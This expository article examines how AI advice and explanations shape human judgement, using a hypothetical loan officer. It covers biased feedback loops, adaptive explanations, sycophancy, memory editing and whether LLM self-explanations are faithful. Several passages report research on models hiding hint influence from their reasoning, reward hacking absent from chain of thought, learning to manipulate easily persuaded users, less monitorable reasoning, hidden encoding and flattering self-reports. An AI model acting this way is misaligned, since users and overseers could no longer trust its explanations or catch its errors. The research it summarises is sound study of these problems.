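*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured what happens when an AI learns from slightly biased people and then advises others. Fifty participants saw sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" for 53% of all the sets.

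The researchers trained an image network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as more sad. A network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias, so the amplification came from the human answers.

The network's bias depended on how noisy its training answers were. When the researchers changed 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random answers, 53% of them "more sad", the network classified every set as more sad. If nothing in the images helps to predict the answer, always choosing the more common one gives the fewest errors. Similarly, if the officer approves 53% of borderline applications for reasons that aren't in the files, a model trained to predict her decisions might recommend approving all of them.

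A new group then did the task with advice from the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the two differed. Their first answers also became biased, even though they gave these before seeing the advice on that set. They chose "more sad" for 49.9% of sets before working with the network and for 56.3% while working with it, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials.

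The bias didn't build up in the same way when people took the network's place. Participants who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" for 55% of new sets, not reliably more than the first group, and people who saw these participants' answers didn't become more biased over time. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the danger comes from the AI's bias, not from learning from an AI.

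The network learned from one group's answers and advised a different group, but it didn't learn from the second group. The experiment therefore tested each half of the loop, but only separately. The loan officer completes the loop because she corrects the system that advises her. Repayments could eventually slow the drift, but only among people who got loans.

### Explanations fitted to their reader

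A system can also adapt its explanations to the user. According to *Adaptation* (Buhl, Wrede and colleagues, 2026), early software tended to treat users' characteristics as fixed, but some newer systems have begun to adjust while they explain.

*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), a study from Bielefeld University, describes such a system in detail. The software explains the board game Quarto and keeps a partner model, which is a set of estimates about the person it is addressing (the explainee). The model records how well she probably understands each fact about the game. It also estimates four traits from her reactions:

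- expertise, from how often she clicks a smiley to show that she has understood
- cognitive load, meaning how much of her working memory is in use, from her typing speed and deletions, and from her estimated expertise
- attentiveness, from how often she reacts at all
- cooperativeness, from how often she types something of substance, such as a question

After each turn, the software updates these probability estimates and calculates which next step is likely to improve her understanding most. It can introduce a fact, elaborate on one or answer a question, and it has several ways to do each. In Quarto, for example, your opponent chooses the piece you have to place. The software would state this rule plainly to a beginner, but might tell an experienced player that it differs from chess. If she doesn't react and seems inattentive, repeating the point becomes a better choice than giving an example,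 because the software assumes examples take more attention to follow.

The researchers randomly divided 199 people into three groups. The first got a fixed explanation and couldn't respond to it. The second could click smileys and ask questions, but the software updated only its estimates of what they knew. The third used the full partner model. Everyone then answered 32 questions about the game.

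Only the third group scored reliably higher than the first, both on general understanding and on questions that required deeper understanding. The second group scored in between and didn't differ reliably from either. The researchers conclude that the broader partner model helps, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two adaptive versions didn't differ reliably. Both adaptive versions also averaged about 147 turns, compared with 80 for the fixed explanation, so some of the benefit could have come from hearing more.

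The groups didn't differ reliably in satisfaction or in how well they felt they understood. People found the adaptive explanations easier to control but less consistent. A company that only asked users to rate the explanations might not have discovered that one kind taught people more.

The rules of Quarto don't change, and the software wasn't explaining its own advice. In an adaptive adviser, a partner model would be one more changing part. The officer might get a shorter explanation in June because the software now classifies her as an expert. She might then wrongly infer that the omitted reasons no longer count.

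Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, suggest deriving every reader's explanation from one causal model of the system. The software would hide details that a type of reader doesn't need and add others. An engineer might learn which variable made an autonomous car brake, while a passenger might learn which traffic rule did. They haven't implemented this. Using the same model for both explanations would let a bank check whether the officer's short one is compatible with the auditor's long one.

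### Chosen for understanding or for acceptance

Software that adapts explanations needs a goal. The Bielefeld software is designed to help users understand, but a company could more easily measure how often users accept the advice, and aiming for acceptance can favour different explanations.

Suppose a system's yes-or-no advice is right 75% of the time. With explanation A, users accept 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. With explanation B, they accept 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Because there are only two options, a user who rejects wrong advice decides correctly.

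| Share of all cases | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 60% | 52.5% |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 5% | 17.5% |
| Right advice, rejected | 15% | 22.5% |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 20% | 7.5% |
| **All accepted advice** | **80%** | **60%** |
| **All correct decisions** | **65%** | **70%** |

Users accept the advice more often with explanation A, but they make more correct decisions with explanation B. Software that adjusted its explanations to maximise acceptance would choose A, and users would make more mistakes than with B.

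However, A would lead to more correct decisions than B if the system improved until its advice was right more than 83% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same. A user who followed all the advice in this example would be right 75% of the time, which is more often than with either explanation. To improve on that, B would have to help users tell right advice from wrong more reliably. For instance, if they accepted 80% of the right advice and still accepted 30% of the wrong advice, they would be correct in 77.5% of cases.

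Explanations and human judgement often fail to improve on the AI's advice alone. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If a bank finds that its officers would do better by accepting every score, it should ask what they are meant to contribute before trying to make the explanations more persuasive.

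Fitting an argument to a user can increase acceptance even when the recommendation stays the same. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three comparable pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers had assigned the ranking the AI would recommend in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. For some participants, the AI adapted its manner to their personality, and for some, it framed its arguments around their demographic profile and values. Neither adaptation changed the recommendation or the evidence.

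Adapting the AI's manner to each participant had no reliable effect on the participants' rankings. Adapting its arguments raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. Participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but the researchers detected no change in how correct or trustworthy they considered the AI, or in four other ratings.

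No ranking was objectively correct, so the study doesn't show that people chose worse. But the AI's ranking had nothing to do with the participant, so moving towards it wasn't a sign of better understanding either. A bank would face the same ambiguity if officers began to accept more scores after it personalised the explanations. It could resolve this by giving officers some past cases where it knows the advice was wrong and checking whether they accepted more of those too.

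### Flattery and training on user feedback

AI systems are sycophantic when they flatter users or favour their existing views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the effects of sycophancy on 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to sharing money with a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help or after talking to one of two chatbots, one instructed to be more sycophantic than the other.

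Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's view than one that opposed it. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with correct answers. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its bias, since even a one-sided adviser can mention something the user had overlooked.

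The more sycophantic chatbot had a 59-point bias towards supporting arguments. It brought people's choices together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no chatbot did. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

This is good evidence that sycophantic advice doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. But the experiment varied the chatbot's instructions and didn't let it learn from a user over time. If the officer's system had stopped raising the objections she used to dismiss, she would hear fewer of the arguments that made the chatbot useful in the experiment.

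Other research found more harm in personal matters. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others, in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and increased their trust in the AI and dependence on it. Participants in that study preferred sycophantic AI, whereas in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the extra sycophancy made the chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable. Both results could be true if people like some validation but not too much.

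Training on user feedback can turn such preferences into model behaviour. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in trials before the release had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also said that stored memories could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

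In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training for human approval makes language models more correct or only more convincing. After such training, people with limited time approved more of the answers, but the answers weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people judged to be right rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. Training produced the same difference as the one between explanations A and B, without anyone choosing it.

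In a second experiment from 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded manipulative answers, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others normally. An average over all users could easily hide this, so a company that personalises explanations should also check how the explanations affect the users who are easiest to persuade.

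### Memories that users can inspect

A user can contest what a system has learned about her only if she can find it. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has long argued for scrutability, meaning that people should be able to inspect and correct a system's model of them. Software she developed in the 1990s stored each entry about a user with the evidence for it, so the user could see where the entry came from.

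Current assistants offer part of this. ChatGPT users can read and delete saved memories in a list in their settings, or tell the chatbot to change one. They can also turn memory off or use a temporary chat that doesn't draw on it. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations launched without a similar list of everything it had inferred. Anthropic's Claude, which gained memory for many paying users in 2025, keeps a summary that they can read and edit. According to Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT has also let users connect financial accounts and save "financial memories" since June 2026.

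Suppose the officer's assistant has stored the sentence "User prefers to approve seasonal workers." She can see this is wrong, because she approves them only if they return to the same employer each year. She can correct the sentence in a few seconds, but she can't tell from it whether it affected today's advice, or how much.

Deleting a memory may not remove all its effects. The assistant may have used it to write another note, and if the bank has trained a model on earlier conversations, what the memory recorded may still influence the weights. A user can also edit memories to make the assistant more agreeable. If the officer deletes a note that two of her borrowers, both seasonal workers, defaulted, she can still inspect and edit the assistant's memory, but its advice gets worse.

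### Whether control can replace explanation

Users who can correct a system may not need to understand it. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI*, similarly argue that people should learn to teach AI systems instead of relying on the systems to get better at explaining themselves. Their paper proposes the idea but doesn't test it.

Control can be enough without an explanation when the user can judge the result immediately. An officer who wants shorter summaries can ask for them and see whether she gets them, without knowing how the software shortens text. She can't check a correction to credit scores this way, since she won't know for months whether it was an improvement. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that users can't make informed corrections if explanations are inadequate.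 They might even correct a misinterpretation that the system never made.

Some controls can produce explanations. If the officer switches off the note about seasonal workers and the assistant's recommendation changes from yes to no, she learns that the note mattered in this case. She should repeat both runs a few times, because a language model's answers can vary even when nothing in the input has changed. This works when she suspects a particular note, but she won't want to test 200 notes one by one.

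Cabitza and Natali (2022), in *Open, multiple, adjunct. Decision support at the time of relational AI*, propose instead that people make and record their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, which would serve as a second opinion. They acknowledge that this extra step could make a system seem less usable and reduce its adoption.

The bank could also use the recorded decisions to look for drift in the officer's own judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the drift showed up in the answers people gave before seeing the advice. If the officer's first decisions on similar files moved steadily towards the system's over a year, the bank could investigate whether she was learning from it or picking up its errors. But the system's scores would still reflect her old corrections, so the bank would also need a version trained without them if it wanted an independent second opinion.

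### When users explain themselves to the system

An override records that the officer disagrees but not why. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users should explain their judgements to AI systems, partly so that the systems can later explain themselves in similar terms. It also describes software that already accepts some of this information. One version of the database tool Query-by-Browsing lets users edit the rule it has inferred from their choices. A system called FRANK questions a user whose new answer seems to contradict an earlier one, and lets her reject or modify its explanation.

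Correcting a model's explanations can also change what the model relies on. In 2020, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to recognise diseased plants and found that it was using parts of the image outside the leaves. When they penalised it for relying on areas that an expert had marked as irrelevant, it used the leaf tissue instead. The correction was easier than it would be in lending because the evidence was visible and the expert knew where to look.

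Much of what Dix and colleagues describe is still a proposal. For example, a user could adjust the bars in a SHAP chart to show how much each feature mattered to her own decision. Or, when the officer wants to approve an applicant, the system could show her a very similar one who was rejected, and she could reply that only the applicant she favors has worked for the same employer for six winters. The system would then have to learn from that difference as well as from her decision.

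This is technically difficult because people's reasons often apply only to cases like the one in front of them. A recruiter may choose one candidate for her publications and another for his industrial experience, without believing that either is always necessary. Restricting a model to certain features is easy, but making it use a particular feature for a particular kind of case may require changing the learning method.

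A stated reason can also be wrong or incomplete. If training rewards the system for giving explanations that match the officer's, it may learn to mention returning employers while the score still depends on something else. *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cycle of explanation, feedback, updating and governance, in which the people accountable for a system oversee how it changes. The paper presents this as a position to guide future research and does not test it.

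The bank can at least check the officer's reason. It could look up whether seasonal workers who return to the same employer repay more often than those who don't, using loans that other officers approved as well as her own 13. If they do, the bank can train the system on those repayments and leave her corrections out. The next ski instructor's high score would then be some evidence that she was right.

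## Whether an assistant can explain itself

The loan officer can question the general assistant she uses alongside the score, though she can't question the score itself. Suppose she describes a ski instructor who wants a loan, the assistant recommends approval, and she types "Why?" Most people probably now find out why an assistant advised something by asking it this way. The reply is a self-explanation, a language model's account of why it gave its answer. The model writes this account as it writes any other text, by producing one likely word after another, and that process doesn't guarantee that the account matches what led to the advice.

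### Four kinds of self-explanation

An assistant can offer four kinds of account, and different things would make each of them true:

| Kind | Example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning before the answer | "His income stops in May, but his savings cover six months, so..." | These steps helped to produce the recommendation |
| Justification afterwards | "I recommended approval because of his savings." | His savings affected the recommendation |
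| Report about an internal state | "I was unsure about this one." | The model was in that state, and the state caused the report |
| Citation of a memory or document | "This is based on your note about seasonal workers." | The note supports the claim, and it affected the recommendation |

Written reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, comes before the recommendation and so can help cause it, but it doesn't always, because the model's internal computation may favour one answer before the reasoning begins. The officer also may not see the original reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the internal computation, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation on the user's screen. Each step can lose information. For example, a summary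 might leave out that the model got a figure wrong and then corrected it.

A justification can be a good argument for the answer without describing how the model reached it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

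Updates complicate this further. If the officer gets the advice on Monday and asks for reasons on Friday, the supplier may have replaced the model in between. In that case, the new model reads Monday's conversation and explains, in the first person, a recommendation that a different model made.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) sets two conditions for reports about internal states. A report must be accurate, and it must arise from the process it describes. An assistant that says it is unsure about every seasonal worker will sometimes be accurate, but only by coincidence.

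Citations can mislead in a similar way. The officer can open the note and see that it supports the advice, but the assistant might have given the same advice without it. Jonas Wallat and colleagues reported in 2024 that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were to documents the model had not actually relied on.

### Planting a hint

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

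Researchers test language models in much the same way. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. They then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint:

faithfulness rate = switched cases that mention the hint / all switched cases

Suppose the bank runs 100 old applications through the assistant twice, once with the added line "The branch manager would approve this." The recommendation switches to approval in 20 cases, and the assistant's reasoning includes the manager's view in five of those, a rate of 25%. The other 80 cases don't count because the hint didn't visibly affect them. The bank should also rerun the applications without the hint, since some recommendations may change by chance.

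The best-known experiment of this kind is a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen's team added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail isn't a sign that an explanation is complete.

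Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding models for correct outcomes during training made their reasoning only modestly more faithful, and that the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn more reward, this appeared in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. An update can therefore teach an adaptive system a new habit that almost never appears in its reasoning, and anyone who relies on that reasoning to follow the system could miss it.

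### One model, three different rates

Young repeated the test in 2026 on twelve models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Overall rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, almost twice the rate in the 2025 study. In a third study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found a rate of 59% for the same model, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. The studies differed in their methods, including how they judged whether a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. When Young applied three ways of judging this to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests all found that models often leave out hints that influenced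 them, but the rate measured for a given model can vary considerably with the test.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. In Young's test, models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to sycophancy. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds for assistants in use, an assistant may not mention that a useful note from the officer influenced its advice.

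Where she looks for reasons may matter even more. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler cause may be that final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning. Either way, an officer who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

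### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. Any explanation in ordinary language must omit most of a network's computation, so its failure to mention the hint doesn't show that the stated reasons are false.

For example, the branch manager's opinion might lead the assistant to focus on the ski instructor's savings instead of his lack of summer income. The reasoning about savings would then help produce the recommendation, even though it didn't mention the manager's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that hints can work partly this way, by changing the reasoning without appearing in it.

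Researchers gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". By the usual standard, at least 80% of the resulting reasoning was unfaithful. They applied two other tests to those cases. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had mattered. In the second, they trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether this changed its answer. For one model, at least half of the reasoning they could test contained a step that mattered.

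The models also got repeated attempts. In 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Repetition hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the officer normally gets only one answer. If every question were alike, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would still have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). If the manager's opinion changed the decision, an explanation that leaves it out fails the officer, even if the rest is true.

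### Removing a memory

The test also works in reverse. The officer can switch off the saved note about seasonal workers, see whether the recommendation changes, and compare the result with the assistant's explanation:

| | Explanation mentions the note | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changes without the note | The explanation is right that the note mattered | The explanation leaves out something that mattered |
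| Recommendation stays the same | The note may have played no part, or there may have been other sufficient reasons | There is no sign of a problem |

The bottom-left result can be misleading. Suppose the note and the applicant's savings would each have been enough for approval. Removing only one of them wouldn't change the decision, so a tester could wrongly conclude that neither mattered unless they also tried removing both.

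ContextCite, a method that Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT published in 2024, can handle many notes at once. It removes random selections of passages from a model's input and measures how likely the model is to still give its original answer. It then fits a simple model that estimates how much each passage contributed, much as LIME does for the fields of an application form. The bank could compare the passages that contributed most with the ones the assistant cites.

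### Stated reasons that made no difference

Hint tests check for reasons that an explanation leaves out, but an explanation can also include reasons that did not affect the advice. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test for such reasons. The test changes the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implied. If the assistant calls the ski instructor's savings decisive, the officer can resubmit his application with no savings. If the assistant still recommends approval, she has reason to doubt the explanation.

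*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests a model's reasoning by inserting errors into it and tracking their effect. If the reasoning contains "his savings cover six months", a tester could change "six" to "one" and let the model continue from there. If the model still reaches the same recommendation, it probably wasn't depending on that step, although it might have noticed the error and corrected it.

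These tests are only indirect. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for faithfulness as long as nobody knows the model's true reasoning. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) try to avoid this problem by using tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps the model must have computed. They used these tasks to label 3,066 pieces of reasoning from ten models, then checked whether established faithfulness measures agreed with the labels.

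Most measures did little better than chance. The best one for whole pieces of reasoning scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For single steps, the best score was 0.59. The labels were only possible for unusual tasks, so the measures might do better or worse on loan advice. But a bank shouldn't accept a supplier's faithfulness score without asking how it was checked.

### Reasoning that others can monitor

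Even unfaithful reasoning can be useful if it helps someone detect mistakes. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a person or program can detect it from the model's reasoning or answers better than a simple baseline can. They argue that monitorability and faithfulness need separate evidence.

In one experiment, a model answered factual questions with and without a hint from an authority. A monitor with access to the model's reasoning correctly told the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the reasoning had helped it, or that the reasoning was faithful.

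In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable. Under Li and colleagues' distinction, we can't infer from this whether the reasoning had also become less faithful. But a bank can't assume that reading an assistant's reasoning will work as well after a change of model as before. Researchers have also found that models can encode information in their reasoning that human readers don't notice.

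### Reports from the inside

A model might be able to report on its own internal states, which would make some self-explanations more than guesses. In 2025, Lindsey tested this by recording the internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. Since the conversation contained no clue to the concept, a correct report had to depend on the model's internal state. But an injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and detecting one is very different from identifying why an applicant got a recommendation.

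Researchers have also tested whether models can describe habits they acquired in training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices or insecure code, without labeling the examples as risky or insecure. The models could later describe the tendencies they had learned.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found little sign that models can describe their ordinary habits. They ran nine behavioural tests on twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One test measured, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

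| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |

The models seem to have had a rough idea of how AI assistants behave but no special knowledge of their own behaviour. Asking about "you" consistently made the answers more flattering. The newest and largest models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

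These results don't contradict Betley's. Intensive training on one unusual habit may leave a trace that a model can describe, while small differences between ordinary assistants may not. The differences that matter to the loan officer are probably mostly small ones like these. If she asks the assistant whether it would stand by its recommendation if she objected, and it says yes, she learns very little, and she would learn more by objecting and seeing what it does.

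### Whether the self-description keeps up with updates

After an update, an assistant's account of itself may change along with its behaviour, or it may still describe the earlier version. Atkinson and colleagues showed that the account and the behaviour can change at different times. They trained a language model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. For example, the model might choose for Gregor Samsa between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other features. A hidden formula with random weights determined each character's preferences, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense.

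The model saw only the choices during training. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each feature and compared its reports with the weights implied by its choices. These are the average correlations at two points in training:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Choices compared with the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports compared with the model's own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

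The earlier version had largely learned the task but couldn't describe how it did so. The later version could describe its own method, although nobody had trained it to. The low figure shows only that the earlier version described its current preferences badly, not that it was describing its old ones.

The researchers also looked for the cause and found that, in the later version, information about preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that this made it available to the parts that produce words. In a further test with 32 pairs of models, those that reported accurately used more similar parts of the added weights for choosing and for reporting. Their average similarity was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for those that reported inaccurately. The two groups overlapped, so the measure couldn't show whether a particular assistant's reports were accurate.

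The delay largely disappeared when the same model was allowed to reason before answering, and a model from another family didn't show it. But if a supplier stops each round of training as soon as the advice is good enough, it could release a version whose self-description hasn't caught up with its behavior.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which also made the models give harmful replies on other subjects. In a second update, they trained the same models on the right answers. At each stage, they scored the harmfulness of the models' replies from 0 to 1 and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good or evil.

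Both scores rose and fell with the training, but by different amounts. The second update lowered the average harmfulness of the replies from 0.71 to 0.43 and the self-ratings from 0.62 to 0.14. The smaller models in particular rated themselves as almost harmless while still giving harmful replies. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt but averaged the self-ratings. Still, anyone who checked the repair by asking the smaller models to rate themselves would have been too optimistic.

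The match between behaviour and self-ratings could also arise without self-knowledge. A model that has learned to give wrong or harmful answers may give them to every kind of question, including whether it is good or evil. Training that restores its ordinary answers also restores its ordinary answer to that question. A more convincing test would use an update that changed one habit but not the general tone of the answers.

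Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it is meant to describe. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at some narrow predictions, but the training also changed how they behaved, so the tuned model, in the paper's words, "partly describes the model it used to be". Repeating the training might not help, since each round could change the behaviour again.

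No published study seems to have tested the case that matters most to the officer, in which an assistant in regular use gets a routine update and users then ask it to explain the same advice as before. The bank could run a small test itself by asking the assistant about the same 100 applications before and after each update, removing from each application the factor the assistant calls decisive, and counting how often the recommendation changes. If the count fell from 80 to 50 after an update, the explanations would have become less dependable, even if they sounded the same.

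Changes outside the weights raise a simpler problem. If the bank connected a statement reader last week, the model's weights contain no information about it, so the assistant can describe this new ability only if its instructions or the tool's description mention it. Otherwise, it might tell the officer that it can't read bank statements, even though she has just watched it read one.

### Explanations that don't fit together

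In March, the assistant recommends approving a ski instructor's loan "because his savings cover six months of repayments". In June, it recommends rejecting another ski instructor whose savings cover seven months. The loan officer can't tell from the explanations alone whether the assistant is inconsistent or has changed.

*Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, offers a way to analyse such cases, which is to treat an old explanation as a rule and apply it to the new case. If the March explanation is read as "approve anyone with at least six months of savings", the June applicant qualifies. The June recommendation contradicts that rule, so the difference needs explaining.

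If the system hasn't changed, both explanations may still be right. Many explanations hold only for similar cases, and the second applicant may have large debts that make his savings less important. One of the explanations may also be wrong, or the method that produces them may give different results by chance. If the system has changed, it may now decide the March case differently, or it may reach the same decision for different reasons, which is explanation drift.

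The officer can narrow this down without access to the assistant's old version by resubmitting the March application several times in June, each time in a new conversation. If the assistant now usually rejects the first ski instructor too, something in the assistant has changed, such as its weights or its stored notes. If it still approves him, she should look for a difference between the two men.

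Asking an assistant opposite questions can reveal incoherence within a single version. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models can give the same answer to logically opposed questions and support it with different reasoning each time. The officer could ask whether the first ski instructor is a better risk than the second, then ask in a new conversation whether the second is a better risk than the first. If the assistant says yes and gives a good argument both times, at least one of the arguments is unreliable.

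Dix and colleagues suggest four ways for a system to deal with inconsistency between its advice and its earlier explanations. It can point out the inconsistency. It can also explain the reason for it, for instance by showing a past case that justifies the difference. It can use earlier explanations as constraints when it learns. Or it can apply each earlier explanation as a fixed rule to all sufficiently similar cases and use the model only for the rest.

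To decide which cases are similar, they propose a distance that gives more weight to features the explanation treats as important:

d(X, Y) = Σ w_f (X_f − Y_f)²

Here *X* and *Y* are two cases and *w_f* is the importance of feature *f*. If savings have a weight of 0.8 and age has a weight of 0.01, an applicant who differs by one unit in savings and five in age is at a distance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.05. One who differs by two units in savings alone is at a distance of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

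Fixed rules would have helped the man who sold his car, but a fixed rule also stays in force after it has become wrong. Dix and colleagues note that fixed rules can also make decisions unstable near a rule's boundary, where an old rule covers one applicant but not a nearly identical one. The paper proposes these strategies without testing them. As with explanation drift, pointing out a change seems safer than preventing it, provided the explanation of the change is true.

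Keeping explanations coherent is harder with language models because sycophancy may lead them to drop sound reasoning when a user disagrees. Coherence also isn't enough, since an explanation that never changes can be wrong, as can a stable attribution.

### The case for asking and the case against believing

The best argument for conversational explanation is that it can answer the user's own question. A SHAP chart shows how much each input contributed, even if the user wanted to know something else. Alan Dix writes that people using any software need to be able to ask "what happened?", "what did I just do?" and "how can I do this again next time?" The officer may want to know why the assistant treated two ski instructors differently, or whether a guarantor would have helped. In a conversation, she can ask that, and ask again if she doesn't understand the reply.

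Research on learning supports this. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) point out that explanations are more likely to help people learn if they build on what those people already know. They also suggest that users may sometimes need no account of the algorithm if they can probe the system or are told about its limitations. People can learn more by producing an explanation than by receiving one, so an assistant might do better to ask the officer what she thinks decided the case before giving its own account.

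The best argument against asking an assistant to explain itself is that a fluent answer is persuasive whether or not it is true. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty warn that explanations can make people feel they understand something when they don't, and that people prefer simple explanations that take little effort. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Conventional explanation methods sometimes fail visibly, for example by returning no counterfactual, whereas an assistant nearly always produces an explanation.

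A careful reader can also accept plausible reasoning that is wrong. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of its security, and the correct answer. The analyses came from three models, and the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one case, it unanimously accepted a claim that certain characters would make the program write past the end of its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the first such character. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other much more often than the jury agreed with either of them. A loan officer usually has less information than the jury did, because nobody has given her the correct answer.

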